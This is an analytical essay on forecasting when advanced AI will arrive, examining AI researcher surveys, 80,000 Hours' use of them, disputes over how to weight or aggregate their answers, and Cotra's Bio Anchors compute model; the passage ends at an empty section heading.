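That same month 80,000 Hours released a much longer profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), which listed surveys of machine learning experts as background that newcomers needed. The heading of its first argument claimed that many AI experts saw a "non-negligible chance" of outcomes as bad as extinction. According to a reader's digest, *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, the median researcher in several surveys put that chance at between 2% and 5%. Opinions varied widely in the 2022 survey, where 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome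 and 25% gave zero.

Later in the profile, Hilton turned to dates, using the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues as one data point alongside Open Philanthropy's models. He drew on other people's estimates, made by various methods, for his own guess of a 10% risk of existential catastrophe within 100 years. He added that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others well above 50%.

Hilton also faced an objection to his review of software engineering as a career, where he had written that many experts "now think" current machine learning methods could well lead to transformative AI. A reader whom 80,000 Hours had invited to comment on the draft said that "now" implied a growing share of experts, and asked for evidence. A senior figure at Anthropic replied that the share was growing and that the point should stay. Hilton kept the sentence without citing any evidence for it.

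When the reader raised this on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hilton replied that the closest data were the three surveys of NeurIPS researchers, in which the median expert gave about a one in four chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2036. He acknowledged that HLMI is not the same as transformative AI, that respondents might expect it to come from some other method, and that without earlier surveys of this kind he could not show that opinion had changed. He had relied mainly on conversations with people in the field, and thought he should probably have written a longer footnote.

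The surveys were weaker support than "closest data" suggests. Their main question was when HLMI would arrive, not which methods would produce it, and the 50% date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so it did not show researchers growing more confident in machine learning. The reader still thought the Anthropic employee was probably right, and would have accepted "many experts believe". The surveys could support that wording, which claims that the view was respectable, but the word "now" made it a claim about a trend.

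80,000 Hours has since replaced the profile, as Qureshi (2025) explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*. In the new profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the staff write that powerful systems are likely to arrive sooner than they once thought.

### Todd's comparison of five groups

In March 2025, as 80,000 Hours was turning its strategy toward AGI, Todd reviewed forecasts from different kinds of experts in the organisation's *Shrinking AGI timelines*. He began by saying that no experts could tell a layperson when AGI would arrive, and that there were only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". He compared five groups by the year by which each saw a 25% chance of AGI.

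| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Weaknesses Todd listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | Selected for optimism, reasons to hype, no forecasting expertise, too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 | No forecasting expertise, inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 | Apparently selected for interest in AI, skill may not extend to the long term |
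| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2047 | Less knowledge of AI, forecasts older than ChatGPT, some already wrong |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters | 2023 | About 2029 | Selected for thinking AI important, skill may not extend to the long term |

The dates do not all refer to the same event. The researchers' date is for HLMI, the three groups of forecasters used a four-part definition of AGI that includes robotics, and Todd called the company leaders' definition unclear. He also seems to have worked out the leaders' 2026 date himself, since by his account they were saying that AGI would arrive in two to five years, not giving a year by which it had a 25% chance of arriving.

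Todd was "sceptical" of the researchers' specific numbers. Like Karnofsky, he thought that doing AI research did not make someone good at forecasting it. He was also puzzled that the researchers expected full automation so much later, giving it only a 20% chance by 2079. They may have imagined that people would still want human priests, or they may not have thought carefully.

He reported another answer that is just as hard to reconcile with 2032. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job, the job respondents knew best, by 2033. Yet the combined forecast gave about a 25% chance that machines could do every task, including AI research, by around the same time. Differences in the questions and in how the answers were combined may account for some of the gap.

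Todd's choice of answer therefore determined where researchers ranked in his table. HLMI places them between Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters, while full automation would put their 25% date after 2079, more than thirty years later than any other group's. Todd chose HLMI because it is more informative about when AI might speed up scientific research. But a writer who uses a survey's earlier milestone and treats the later one as a sign of carelessness should expect skeptics to use the later one and dismiss the earlier.

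Todd gave some weight to every group, without saying how much, and summarized their views without settling on a date. He wrote that experts think AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, "but many think it'll be much ...", so expert opinion could neither establish that AGI would arrive by then nor rule it out. He preferred to reason from the drivers of AI progress, as he had in his longer article.

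The survey supports a fairly safe lower bound on the chance of AGI by 2030. The researchers' combined forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 25% around 2032, so its figure for 2030 lies between the two. Even if they had overstated the chance by half, it would still be too high to call AGI by 2030 impossible. Someone who disregarded the survey could arrive at a lower figure, since Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors* gives only 8% by 2036, so doubting the researchers' competence is not in itself a reason to expect AGI soon.

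### Why 25% and not 50%

Todd did not explain why he compared the dates by which groups gave a 25% chance. One practical advantage is that Samotsvety had given a 28% chance by 2030, so he could infer its 25% date but not its median. The choice also suits readers deciding between long training and acting now, because they need to know the chance of an early arrival.

Using the 25% date also changes the impression the table makes. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2032 and a 50% chance by 2047, seven and 22 years after Todd wrote. Todd gave both dates in the text but only the earlier one in the table, where the dates for four of the five groups fall between 2026 and 2032. A reader who skims the table could easily conclude that most experts expect AGI by about 2032, when the researchers' forecast gave a 75% chance that it would not arrive by then.

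A 25% date also doesn't show how much researchers agree. The average chance of HLMI by 2032 would be 25% if each of 100 researchers gave it a 25% chance, but also if 25 of them were certain that it would arrive by then and the other 75 were certain that it wouldn't. The real survey's answers were widely scattered and lay somewhere between these two extremes.

### The airplane argument

Todd mainly concluded from the survey that a significant fraction of researchers considered something like AGI a realistic near-term possibility. To explain why a minority view should matter, he asked readers to imagine that 30% of experts say their airplane will explode and 70% say it won't. He wrote that it would be reasonable to act as if there were a significant risk of an explosion, even without a consensus.

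The argument is Wiblin's fire insurance with higher odds, and it works for the airplane because staying on the ground is cheap and completely effective. Let *p* be the chance of disaster after hearing the experts, *e* the share of that risk that acting removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

p × e × L > C.

If missing the flight costs $1,000, the passenger values their life at $10 million and staying behind removes all the risk, then staying behind is worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds one in 10,000. The passenger should still not board even if the 30% had a terrible record.

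The AI case differs in what the experts predict. The 30% predict the explosion itself, whereas the researchers' 25% is the chance that HLMI arrives, which might turn out well. Estimating the chance of disaster also requires the probability that HLMI leads to catastrophe. If that is 5%, the top of the range that Hilton's reader reported, the chance of HLMI by 2032 followed by catastrophe is about 1.25%, or one in 80.

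That second probability also has critics. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that some of the questions told respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions. Multiplying the probability by the chance that HLMI is built addresses part of his objection, but a writer who quotes the 5% alone omits that assumption.

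Acting on AI risk is also much less effective than staying off an airplane. Wiblin guessed in 2017 that doubling the effort would cut the existing risk by about 1%. Suppose that doubling it cost $10 million a year for 20 years, or $200 million. If mosquito nets save a life for every $5,000, the same money would save 40,000 lives. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the safety work saves more lives on average whenever *p* is above one in 2,000. One in 80 is 25 times that threshold, so it would still be above it if the researchers' probabilities were ten times too high.

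If the work is a thousand times less effective than Wiblin guessed, *p* has to exceed one half, and no survey of AI researchers has produced a figure close to that. So the argument holds even if the minority is very unreliable, as long as somebody knows how to reduce the risk, and fails if nobody does. A skeptic would do better to dispute the 1% than to point to the 70% of experts who disagree. Wiblin acknowledged this weakness when he wrote that new methods of building AI might make current research obsolete.

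Even when the argument succeeds, it shows only that people should do something about AI, not which date they should prepare for. The airplane comparison concerns a single flight, but career plans depend on when AI arrives. A student who abandons a doctorate to be useful by 2030 may be worse placed if AI arrives in 2047, so researchers who give late dates deserve a hearing for the same reason as those who give early ones. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Todd has since encouraged individuals to ask instead when their own impact will peak, and argued that they still have time to invest in themselves on all but the most extreme short timelines.

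Ord made the point about late dates at length in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought. His equivalent of the airplane example is a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as if it won't. But he used the AI Impacts surveys mainly for the wide range of dates in their forecasts. By AI Impacts' figures, the 2023 forecast does not reach 90% until 2186, and Ord thinks everyone's forecast should have roughly that shape. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

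Toby Ord concludes that governments and universities should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, while people already working on AI risk may be betting on it. He had made a similar mistake himself. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared AGI was too close, and after it came out he thought there was no time for another book. He now estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving first.

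## Reasons given for discounting the survey medians

Karnofsky and Todd both quoted researcher surveys but advised readers not to rely on them. Some of their reasons imply that advanced AI will arrive later than the researchers predicted, some that it will arrive sooner, and others only make the date less certain. The direction matters because anyone who gives a forecast less weight has to give more weight to something else.

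Karnofsky read the 2016 survey as giving a 20% chance of HLMI by 2036. A funder who gives that figure half the weight, and the other half to the 8% in Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors*, gets 14%. If the other half goes to a forecast of 40%, the result is 30%. The survey is discounted equally in both cases, so doubting it is not enough to justify an earlier or a later date.

### Quick answers

Karnofsky's main objection in 2016 was that respondents were answering off the cuff. He thought hard forecasts improved when people broke the question into parts and investigated each one. At GiveWell, he had found that estimating a charity's cost-effectiveness step by step revealed important considerations.

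He was writing about the TOP100 group, but the later surveys support him. Grace and colleagues estimated that the 2023 questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, and it covered many topics besides the date of HLMI. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of experts who receive surveys every month, which gives them repeated chances to think about the future of AI.

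A hasty guess can be too early or too late, so this objection only makes the date less certain, though perhaps much less certain. If Muehlhauser was right that people with no clear idea say 10 to 50 years, a median of hasty guesses is weak evidence about AI.

Counting only the people who have thought hardest about AI could introduce a different bias. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about extinction or a similar disaster from AI gave it a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues could not tell whether thinking about the subject had improved people's answers or whether worried people had thought about it more. The same problem would arise with predicted dates.

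In *FAQ*, her October 2025 reply to critics of the surveys, Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough. She argues that policymakers have to guess anyway, since whether they rush or regulate a technology depends on what they expect from it, and that many informed guesses are often better than one unstated guess. This is a good reply to someone who has no forecast of their own, but a weaker one to Karnofsky, who had spent months working through the open problems with his advisers.

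### Growth in the field

Karnofsky also feared that respondents were extrapolating from the pace of progress when the field was much smaller. By 2016, attendance at NIPS had been rising quickly for about a decade. DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI and several other well-funded laboratories had opened since 2010, and OpenAI's backers alone had committed $1 billion. If progress depends on the number of researchers, forecasters who overlook this growth will predict dates that are too late.

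The error could be large. Suppose the remaining work would take today's researchers 40 years, but their number doubles every five years. After *T* years they will have done

(5 / ln 2) × (2^(T/5) − 1)

years of work at today's pace. That reaches 40 when *T* is about 13.6, so the forecaster would be 26 years too late. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The real effect would be smaller if researchers duplicate one another's work or solve the easy problems first.

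It is harder to show that respondents overlooked growth, because many had noticed progress speeding up. In 2023, 60% said their own area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half. The survey also asked how far each person's area had come toward human-level performance since they joined it. Grace and colleagues projected that pace forward without acceleration and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years.

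Asked directly about HLMI, respondents had given 24 years. Such a gap would arise if they underrated the momentum in their own areas. But HLMI requires machines to match people at everything, including whatever takes longest, so it should arrive later than human-level performance in a typical area.

### Enthusiasm and self-selection

Karnofsky was also concerned that the medians might be too early, because people who agree to answer questions about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it and so expect it too soon. Müller and Bostrom's results are consistent with this. The median was 2050 for the TOP100 group but 2040 for all groups combined, which included participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence.

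To try to prevent this kind of bias, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. But citation counts had no significant effect on predicted HLMI dates.

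Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and people from this group were only 84% as likely to reply as the average. Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would have produced an earlier date, whereas critics suspected it would have produced a later one.

The correction is small, though. Graduates of Asian universities made up about 39% of the HLMI respondents whose region was known, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise that to about 46%. Shifting the forecasts of 7% of the sample by 11 years changes the average by less than a year.

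Comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot show whether AI researchers as a profession are too optimistic, because both groups chose to work on AI and could share any excess enthusiasm. Applied to the whole profession, Karnofsky's concern still implies a later date, but nobody has measured how much later.

### Research skill and forecasting skill

Todd's main objection in 80,000 Hours' review of forecasts was that someone can publish AI papers by specializing in one type of algorithm, which doesn't make them good at judging trends across the field or choosing accurate probabilities.

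Grace and colleagues largely agree, writing that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly and that wide disagreement among their own respondents means few of them can be close to the truth. They add that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. That is true if the errors cancel out, but averaging does not remove an error that most respondents share, such as overlooking the field's growth.

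Researchers' lack of forecasting skill doesn't show whether their dates are too early or too late, but Todd thought they were too late because the researchers had already underestimated progress on particular tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar underestimate. The median expert on its panel expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one batch of the problems, although later batches may be harder.

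The evidence is mixed. Researchers in the newer surveys predicted later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. They apparently thought the 2016 respondents had been too optimistic about most of these tasks, even though their own predicted date for HLMI was earlier.

### Unfamiliar fields and hidden minorities

Karnofsky thought that transformative AI might depend on work in several fields, and that respondents would misjudge the ones they didn't know. Their dates could be too early if they expected quick progress on problems whose difficulty they had never experienced, or too late if they didn't realize that another field's methods could solve problems that looked hopeless to them.

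The 2023 survey gives slight evidence of the first mistake. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Respondents may see the difficulties in their own work more clearly than in other work, such as nursing. They may also have reasoned that people in computing would be needed to automate the other jobs first.

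He also worried that averaging could hide the views of the best-informed respondents. Suppose 100 people answer a survey, and five of them work on the method that will eventually succeed. If those five give a 90% chance of transformative AI by 2035 and the other 95 give 10%, the average is 14%.

This argument implies an earlier date, but it is only useful to someone who can identify the right minority in advance. Five confident researchers working on an approach that fails would produce the same 14%. Karnofsky relied on advisers who worked on deep learning, which drove most of the later progress. The argument is weaker against the AI Impacts surveys, because NeurIPS and ICML are machine learning conferences, where people working on deep learning are not a small minority.

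Karnofsky wrote that the problems in both directions "seriously undermine the idea of relying on this data." He didn't claim that the forecasts were too early or too late overall.

### How the wording changes the answer

Karnofsky had to argue from general principles, but AI Impacts tested the reliability of its surveys by asking different people similar questions in different words. It assigned the wordings at random, so differences in the answers mostly reflect the questions. The 2023 medians below come from Adamczewski's tabulation.

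| Milestone | When asked for a year | When asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labor | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Depending on the question's wording, the typical researcher gave human-level machines either a 50% chance within 20 years or a 10% chance within 50. Asking for a year rather than a probability produced earlier dates for both milestones, and in the combined HLMI forecasts it cut the time until a 50% chance from 34 years to 17. This may be because asking for a year encourages people to assume that the event will happen, whereas someone asked for a probability can easily write zero.

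Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect, moving the published median from 2047 to 2116. Measured in years from the survey, the ratio between the two forecasts is surprisingly steady. Full automation is 3.5 times as far away as HLMI at the 10% level (14 years against four) and nearly four times as far away at the 50% level (93 years against 24). But the 10% dates are so early that they are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. A donor who plans around a one in ten chance therefore faces a much smaller disagreement than one who plans around the median.

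Wording can distort risk estimates even more. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 study by the institute in which a change of wording altered the answers 750,000-fold. According to Grace and colleagues, the respondents were college graduates estimating existential risk from AI, and those who had seen example odds for unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but they count the wording effects in their own survey as evidence against its accuracy.

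These effects make every date less certain without showing which wording is right. Comparisons over time are more trustworthy, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost unchanged. The longer of the two HLMI forecasts in 2023 was 34 years, still shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

### The 20% chance by 2079

Todd told readers that the same researchers gave only a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079. His figure doesn't match the published forecast, which reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. When Adamczewski applied the survey team's method to the data, the forecast reached 20% in 2051, 28 years before Todd's date.

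Todd's figure of 2079 may describe the median respondent instead of the average of everyone's curves. The median replies in the table would put a 20% chance at roughly 2070 for people asked for a year, and some time after 2073 for people asked for a probability. If so, 2079 is reasonable in itself, but Todd set it beside a 25% chance of HLMI by about 2032, which comes from the average.

The mismatch made the researchers look more inconsistent than they were. If the average is used for both milestones, the 20% dates are 2031 and 2051. The mismatch also exaggerated how much the choice of milestone would have changed Todd's table of expert groups. With full automation as the milestone, the researchers would still have come last, but their 25% date would have been around 2060, which is about 13 years after the 2022 superforecasters' date rather than more than 30.

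### How the analysis changes the date

Adamczewski examined the decisions analysts make to turn survey answers into a published date. His preferred analysis differs from the original in how it fits a curve to each person's answers, how it combines the curves, and whether it treats high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation as one event.

| Version | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
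|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated median for full automation is 2110, six years before the published one.

Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the original curve fits were extremely poor, but replacing them barely changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the other fits were acceptable. The original method sometimes matched two of a person's three answers and ignored the third. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

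How the curves were combined made more difference. The original method takes the mean of the researchers' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by some early year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 40% and 95%. The mean is 28% and the median is 5%. For a much later year, they might say 20%, 90%, 98%, 100% and 100%, giving a mean of about 82% and a median of 98%. The median curve therefore starts lower, which removes much of the early tail, and ends higher.

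The median can also describe very few researchers when opinion is split. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of researchers who put the probability near 0% and another who put it near 100%.

He considered a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which takes extreme answers more seriously. It converts each probability *p* into odds, multiplies the *N* odds together and takes the *N*th root:

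O = [p₁/(1−p₁) × p₂/(1−p₂) × … × p_N/(1−p_N)]^(1/N).

For two people who say 1% and 10%, this gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the result falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean hardly changes. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, and many researchers had given answers of exactly 0% or 100%, so he couldn't use this method.

Adamczewski's treatment of the two milestones probably accounts for much of the change from 2047 to 2073. More than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question as the full-automation question, so he resampled the full-automation answers to give both equal weight. He was moderately confident that combining them was an improvement, because it gives readers one result instead of letting them pick the one they like. He had "very low" confidence in using the median, which he chose mainly because it gives the same answer whether one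 combines years or probabilities.

So 2073 is no more the true survey result than 2047. Adamczewski advised against quoting any single median. He preferred to report that the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with how widely experts disagreed. The middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

### The charge of one-sided discounting

Adamczewski's result strengthened critics' case that effective altruists had heard mainly the early dates. Critics could already point out that most articles quoting the 2023 survey gave only the HLMI date. In a comment on Todd's 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader cited 2073 as the median expert's date for full automation and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Todd answered that he gave little weight to the researchers' forecasts, and that his investments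 already exposed him heavily to short timelines.

Another reader asked why, in that case, Todd had opened the post with predictions from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The reader accused him of "downplaying expert opinion when it challenges the thesis" and emphasizing it when it agreed. Others compared the executives to tobacco companies discussing the safety of tobacco.

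Todd replied that he would neither defer to company leaders nor ignore them, and that his argument didn't rest on their forecasts. He thought it reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars would be in five years. He also pointed out that the researchers his critics cited gave a 25% chance of HLMI by 2032. The reply about cars is weak, as one commenter noted, because carmakers also benefit from exaggerating. The last reply is better, because critics who want readers to respect the survey must also accept its early dates.

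A forum post from autumn 2025, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...*, extends the charge to the whole community. It argues that people repeat predictions of imminent AGI because these are more interesting than predictions for the next century, so anyone who relies on the guesses they happen to hear gets a biased sample. The author had never heard a principled argument for expecting AGI much earlier than researchers and superforecasters do, and warned against confirmation bias.

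Karnofsky's argument about growth could be such a principle, because it gives a reason to expect researchers' dates to be too late. The critics' preferred figures also leave a substantial chance of early arrival. Full automation has a 10% chance by 2037, 14 years after the survey, and Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches 20% by 2048. Someone deciding whether AI risk deserves any money could act on either. The later figures matter more to someone deciding whether to abandon a doctorate or spend an endowment within ten years.

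### A test for even-handed discounting

One way to check an objection for bias is to ask whether it would have counted against the survey if the median had been early. Karnofsky does well on this test because he called the TOP100's answers off the cuff and suspected the respondents of too much enthusiasm, even though their 10% dates supported his own estimate in 2016.

Citing growth in the field calls for a slightly different check, because growth implies an earlier date whatever the median is. The check is whether the person citing it looked equally hard for reasons to expect a later date. Karnofsky listed some of those reasons too.

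In his table, Todd counted a lack of forecasting expertise against both the researchers and the company leaders, who had the earliest date. He was less even-handed when the two milestones conflicted, suggesting that respondents hadn't thought carefully about the later one. Carelessness could just as easily have spoiled the HLMI answers. If the dates had been reversed, with researchers expecting all occupations to be automated by 2047 and all tasks by 2116, a writer who believed in short timelines could have argued that occupations are what matter to the economy.

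Todd chose HLMI because it says more about when AI might accelerate research, a reason that didn't depend on its date. However, the survey's question on AI researchers' own jobs addressed this more directly, and Todd noted that the median chance there rose only from 5% by 2033 to 10% by 2043. He reasonably expected AI that speeds up research to arrive before AI that replaces the researchers, but the occupation question is still relevant by his own criterion, and its answer points to a date much later than 2032.

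Skeptics can fail the same test. The autumn 2025 post put the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under 0.1%, far below the researchers' figure for HLMI, but called this guess as unrigorous as anyone else's. If every forecast is just a guess, the late medians are no better evidence for a late date than the early ones are for an early date. Adamczewski's reason for combining the milestones holds up better, because two descriptions of nearly the same event should get similar dates, regardless of which one gets the later date.

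The test is easier to apply before the results are known. AI Impacts does not appear to have published the HLMI date from its 2024 survey, so funders and advisers could still write down how much weight they will give that date and whether each objection is a reason to adjust it earlier or later.

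## Compute models as the alternative to surveys

Nobody can trace a survey median such as 2061 back to the assumptions that produced it, so a funder who doubts it can only decide to trust it less. A compute model builds the date from separate estimates, such as the future price of chips, and a critic can dispute each of them. Muehlhauser had another reason to want such a model. In his 2016 review, he cited a study of old technology forecasts which suggested that extrapolating a measured trend usually works better than asking experts.

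Muehlhauser put very little weight on the brain-based compute forecasts of the time. Estimates of how much computation the brain performs differed by many powers of ten, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would slow progress more than hardware would.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the method in Bio Anchors, which she released as a draft in September 2020. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to share the draft widely because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view", and said her estimates were still changing. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky nevertheless called Bio Anchors the forecast he found most informative. People still dispute how much it influenced Open Philanthropy's grants.

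### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford the computation to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model whose copies would together count as transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing and AI, published a guide to her calculation.

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She used the human brain as a reference point because it proves that general intelligence is possible.

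Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy had estimated the brain's computation at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A middle value of 10¹⁵ follows if the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one FLOP. Cotra assumed that a machine would be less efficient than a brain and raised the figure tenfold, to 10¹⁶.

A supercomputer in Japan could already run faster than that. But training a model takes far more computation than running it, because the model has to process an enormous number of examples. The amount depends on the model's size and on what Cotra called the effective horizon, which is roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but could take months for one that learns to run research projects.

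Cotra didn't know which horizon was right, so she used a short, a medium and a long one. She also tried three other ways of measuring what it took to produce a human mind. The table gives the typical requirement and weight for each of these six anchors, as Epoch AI reports them.

| Anchor | Assumption | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
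| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback takes up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

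The last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Scott Alexander's February 2022 review of the model, *Biological Anchors* in Astral Codex Ten, gives the short horizon 20% and the long horizon 15%, the reverse of Epoch AI's figures.

The evolution anchor is cruder than it looks in a table. It multiplies the time that animals with neurons have existed, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The calculation treats every animal as a nematode worm because worms vastly outnumber all other animals.

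The other half of the model estimates what a project could afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- **Spending.** The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and the amount would then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.
- **Chips.** The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a millionfold.
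- **Algorithms.** Better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

Multiplying the dollars available in year *t* by the FLOP each dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms gives the affordable effective compute, E(t). If Cᵢ is the uncertain requirement under anchor *i* and wᵢ is that anchor's weight, the chance that a transformative model is affordable by year *t* is

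P(t) = w₁ × P(C₁ ≤ E(t)) + … + w₆ × P(C₆ ≤ E(t)).

The resulting probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The 50% date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying false precision. Karnofsky put the 50% date at about 2055 in his summary and used that date in his 2021 table.

### Agreement with the survey

Researchers in the 2016 survey had given HLMI a 50% chance by 2061, nine years after Cotra's unrounded date. The rest of Cotra's forecast was also close to survey results. According to a literature review from Epoch AI, the 2022 survey's forecast was a 12% chance by 2030, 40% by 2050 and 74% by 2100. Alexander had already based his own expectations partly on the 2016 survey, and he found the model "insufficiently different from what I already believed" to worry about the adjustment.

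A funder who switched from the survey to the Bio Anchors model in 2020 would have moved their median estimate about a decade earlier but given slightly less probability to early dates. The survey reached a 10% probability in 2025, and Bio Anchors reached it in 2031.

Surveys and compute models both point to a date around the middle of the century, but their agreement is weaker evidence for that date if their errors are related. As Muehlhauser had warned, the hardware forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil may have shaped researchers' answers. If a researcher answers 2050 after seeing a chart of computing power, a new chart that also points to 2050 adds little evidence for that date.

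That influence can't be the whole explanation. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kurzweil had predicted AGI in the late 2020s, and Moravec had moved from 2010 to 2040. Researchers who copied either man in 2016 would have given an earlier median than 2061. Cotra's calculation also differed from theirs. They estimated when a computer could run as fast as a brain, while she estimated when someone could afford to train a model of that size, which takes many orders of magnitude more computation.

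A shared sense of what sounds reasonable is harder to rule out. The requirements in the table span thirteen powers of ten, so Cotra's choice of weights mattered, and she chose them at an organization that had been using the surveys for years. Alexander discussed "Platt's Law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's date was 32 years ahead. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past predictions and found that a line fitted to all of them didn't match it well. The match improved after he removed every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead. This is weak evidence of a habit, but such a habit would affect both survey respondents and model builders.

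The two dates were also for different events. HLMI is mostly harder to reach than transformative AI, so people who agree on the year may still disagree about how fast AI is improving. The dates also match only if the HLMI question is used, since the same survey put full automation of labor at 2136. The agreement was some reassurance that Cotra had not made a wild mistake, but it was much weaker evidence than a second measurement would have been.

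### A gap of twelve powers of ten

Lined up from the smallest requirement to the largest, the anchors' weights pass 50% at the medium horizon, between eleven and twelve powers of ten above GPT-3. Suppose the gap in 2020 was exactly twelve. If effective compute grows *g*-fold every year, closing it takes

T = 12 / log₁₀ g

years. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 multiply out to growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Alexander's later review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), puts the growth that forecasters had expected at 3.6-fold and the growth that occurred at 10.7-fold.

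| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | About 30 years | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | About 22 years | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | About 12 years | 2032 |

In the real model, growth changes from year to year and eventually hits limits, and the requirement is a wide range instead of one number. But the simple version shows why the growth rate matters so much. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by less than two years, whereas an error in the growth rate can shift it by a decade.

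Alexander's own test in 2022 had suggested the opposite. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed slower economic growth, slower progress in chips, and faster progress in algorithms. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much." But faster progress in algorithms offset some of the delay from lower spending and slower progress in chips. Because he changed all the inputs at once, the test did not show how much each one mattered.

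### Revisions from 2022 to 2025

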